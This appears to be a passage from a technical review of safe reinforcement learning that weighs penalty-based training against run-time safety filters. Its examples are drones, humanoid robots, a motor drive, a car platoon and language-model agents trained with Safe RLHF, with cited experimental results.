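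Training that penalizes a drone only when its average cost exceeds a limit can still allow severe failures. Suppose the limit is 25. One drone has a cost of 20 on every run, while a second has a cost of 200 on one run in ten and 0 on the rest. Both average 20, so both meet the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) describes this as balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore also measure the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs. In this example, that is 20 for the first drone but 200 for the second, eight times the limit. An algorithm can limit this tail average directly instead of the overall average.

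A limit on the tail makes rare failures count for more, but it still applies to an average. If a third drone caused a disaster with a cost of 200,000 on one flight in 100,000, its average cost over the worst tenth of flights would be 20, which is within the limit.

### The argument over humanoid robots

Supporters of training-based safety argue that neural networks can control systems for which nobody can write or solve a safety model. Könighofer and colleagues, who develop shields, accept much of this. They say neural networks are excellent at approximating poorly understood functions, while formal methods are less capable but can give guarantees. They also note that an agent may need to experience unsafe states to understand its task, and a restrictive shield prevents it from doing so.

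*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) argues for training humanoid robots to act safely without a filter at run time, because they have little spare computing time and their noisy sensors give them inaccurate estimates of their own state. A policy that always runs behind a filter may also never learn the safety rule. Yang and colleagues therefore train in simulation with both a barrier-function filter and a penalty, then remove the filter. They tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 test runs that succeeded.

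| Used in training | Filter kept afterwards | No filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Without a filter at run time, the combined training was only 0.8 percentage points better than the penalty alone, a difference that could be due to chance. With random disturbances in the motion, the difference grew to 4.1 points. Keeping the filter had a larger effect, reducing failures from 7.3 to 1 percent.

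Computing time is a weak reason for removing this filter. The filter has only one constraint, so a short formula gives its output, using about ten multiplications for a velocity in the plane. The policy network that Yang and colleagues ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. A processor that can run that network 50 times a second can also run the formula.

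Their stair-climbing experiment gives a better reason for training with penalties. The barrier function is the distance from the robot's foot to the next stair riser. The simulator has this distance, but the real robot climbed without a terrain sensor, so it couldn't have evaluated the barrier function. The robot trained with the barrier terms climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while one trained without them caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues don't report success rates for these tests.

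The opposing view is that some partial, learned or statistical filter is nearly always available. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for the same type of humanoid with 29 controlled joints, without writing down its dynamics. One network estimates the worst future harm after each action, and a second learns to change the proposed action as little as possible while keeping that estimate acceptable. At run time, the robot evaluates only the policy and the second network, 50 times a second.

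The experiment simulated 4,096 runs in which a robot had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, and another 4,096 in which it was also pushed at the start. The comparison method was a barrier function that treats the robot as a point with adjustable velocity.

| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
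| Simple barrier, most cautious | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simple barrier, less cautious | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Learned | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

Both kinds of filter prevented nearly all violations while the robot was walking, so having 29 joints doesn't by itself make filtering impractical. The less cautious barrier allowed about 12 violations and the learned filter about two, with almost the same return. When something pushed the robot, the learned filter's small advantage over the most cautious barrier could be due to chance, and about one run in seven still ended in a violation.

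These tests don't compare filtering with penalties on the humanoid. The robot without a filter was trained without safety terms, and Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty methods because they performed poorly on this robot. The filter has no formal guarantee, and its tests on the physical robot were demonstrations without failure counts.

Engineers still have to choose a weight with the learned filter, because its own training objective includes a penalty for predicted harm. In a simple braking task, halving the maximum weight hardly changed the share of safe runs, but reducing it to a quarter lowered the share from 100 to 0.01 percent. With the filter, though, the policy no longer has to trade reward against safety. Engineers can also reuse the filter, and a new policy trained with a fixed copy was nearly as safe in the same task.

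Other filters have run on the physical G1. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) lists one that corrects commands from a human operator and another that constrains pretrained policies. Both filters lack onboard perception. The first gets obstacle positions from a headset, and the second assumes that the shape of the robot's surroundings is known in advance.

### Five conditions that rule out a full filter

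Engineers who have no usable model can still train a filter like the humanoid's if they have a simulator or recordings. They would not have a proof that covers every state, but at best a statistical bound for states drawn at random. Without a simulator or recordings, penalty training is difficult too, because the agent would have to learn from real-world failures. A fixed limit on speed or force may still be possible, since setting one requires only a rough idea of how harm arises.

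When a system's variables are too strongly coupled to split it into parts, engineers can't compute its winning region piece by piece. They can still use model predictive shielding, which keeps the safety guarantee if the model is accurate and the backup controller is safe for the whole system. However, this shield is less permissive, because it allows the agent to take only actions from which the backup controller can recover.

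Some robots have no safe fallback action. A humanoid in mid-stride, for example, can't just stop, because it would fall over. A filter can then limit the risk over a fixed number of steps, or choose the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, Zhang and colleagues' robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area. Neither approach guarantees safety indefinitely. Penalty training can't restore that guarantee, because no policy can prevent a violation that has become unavoidable.

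A control step is rarely too short for any filter at all, because a processor fast enough for a neural network usually has time to check one simple constraint, as the humanoid example shows. A short step therefore tends to rule out the more precise filters first, and the remaining one may cover only a single hazard. Engineers can also move the check offline. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) combines a limit on the worst runs during training with a reachable-set analysis of the finished policy. This analysis covers only that policy and the situations examined, and nothing corrects the robot in other situations.

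Running a solver in thousands of parallel simulations takes a lot of computation, which Mestres and colleagues set out to reduce. This may be a reason to leave the filter out of training, but it doesn't prevent engineers from adding one afterwards.

**Some harm doesn't show in the available state.** The robot on the stairs is the clearest example, because its designers could measure the danger in simulation but not at run time. A policy penalized for that danger in simulation can learn to lift the robot's feet higher in response to joint readings. In principle, a second network could learn to predict danger from the same readings and serve as a filter, but it would have no guarantee and could miss the same steps as the policy. A new sensor that detects the danger would make an ordinary filter possible, with a guarantee that depends on the sensor's accuracy.

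Only this last condition gives penalties a clear advantage over run-time checks, and only if someone can measure the harm during training. The other four rule out an exact shield more often than they rule out every filter.

### A motor drive, a platoon and a language-model agent

| Condition | Motor drive | Ten-car platoon | General language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable model | no | no | yes, outside the text |
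| Strong coupling | no | no, only neighbours interact | yes, across long tasks |
| No safe fallback | no | no | sometimes |
| Step budget too short | no | no | not for simple checks |
| Harm not in the state | no | no | yes, for many harms |

Even the slowest lookup of a stored solution fits easily into the motor drive's 150-microsecond step, so the short step doesn't rule out a filter. Training with a penalty could at most reduce the number of corrections the controller needs.

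Penalties were not the only practical option for a platoon, even though the joint shield for three cars was infeasible to compute. Brorholt and colleagues used small shields that took seconds to compute and ruled out the crashes that the penalty-trained cars risked. Penalties become more attractive when many cars interact at a busy junction. Even there, each car could run a check that ends in a stop, although it would wait more often.

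A language-model agent that can take on any task meets most of the conditions. Nobody can model all the consequences of an e-mail, and the harm in a piece of advice may depend on what the reader does months later. Developers therefore train against human judgements of harm. In Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, one model learns to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives its objective, which has the same form as the robot's:

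$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[r_\phi(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[c_\psi(x,y)]\le d,$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $r_\phi$ its helpfulness score, $c_\psi$ its harm score and $\theta$ the weights of the language model. The training program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), training three models in this way takes a lot of memory and computation.

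A limit on the average is even weaker here than for the drone, because harm scores can be negative. If nine harmless answers score −1 each and one very harmful answer scores 9, their average is zero, which satisfies a limit of zero. A later variant replaces the average with a limit that holds with high confidence, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against harm while the model writes. This avoids retraining but brings back computation at run time.

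Penalties are the main practical tool for harms that only human judgement can identify. Rules for tool calls can still stop the same agent from making a forbidden transfer or deleting a file. Developers therefore keep a guarantee for the specific actions that the rules recognise, but lose any guarantee about harm in general.

### Penalties for small harms and filters for large ones

A limit on average harm suits harms that add up, such as wear, noise or wasted energy, because less harm on one day can offset more on another. It doesn't suit a collision with a person. Designers can therefore use a penalty to shape everyday behaviour and a coarse filter for the few outcomes that nothing can offset.

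Suppose the second drone's designers use such a filter to stop it from flying low wherever its sensors detect people, and this prevents 95 percent of the collisions. The chance of hitting someone in 1,000 flights falls from 86 to about 10 percent, and the average cost falls from 20 to 1. The filter needs no model of the drone's whole flight, but it must work at run time whatever penalty weight the training ended with. A filter that only repeated the policy's assessment would prevent far fewer collisions, because the two would tend to fail in the same situations.

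Yang and colleagues make the penalty itself depend on the filter. If $a\cdot u\ge b$ is the barrier condition, $u$ the proposed input and $u_{\text{safe}}$ the corrected one, they add

$$\min(a\cdot u-b,\,0)+\exp\!\big(-\|u-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2\big)-1$$

to the reward, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the second part grows with the size of the correction. Both parts are zero if the proposal is safe. Otherwise the first grows with the violation and the second approaches −1, so the agent learns from a correction without having to crash.

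If the filter stays in place after training, the penalty may be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues give their policy only the task reward and train it with the filter active, so that it learns to work with the corrections. In a driving task, adding the filter only after training reduced the return from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100 to 98.4 percent. But if engineers intend to remove the filter, the penalty is essential. In navigation tests by Yang and colleagues, a policy trained with the filter but no penalty did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with neither.

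A shield's strictness can also change during training. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields that tighten their risk threshold when the agent approaches unsafe regions and relax it as the agent becomes more skilled. In simulation, where a crash harms nobody, designers can start with a loose threshold so the agent experiences some danger, then tighten it before the agent controls a real machine.
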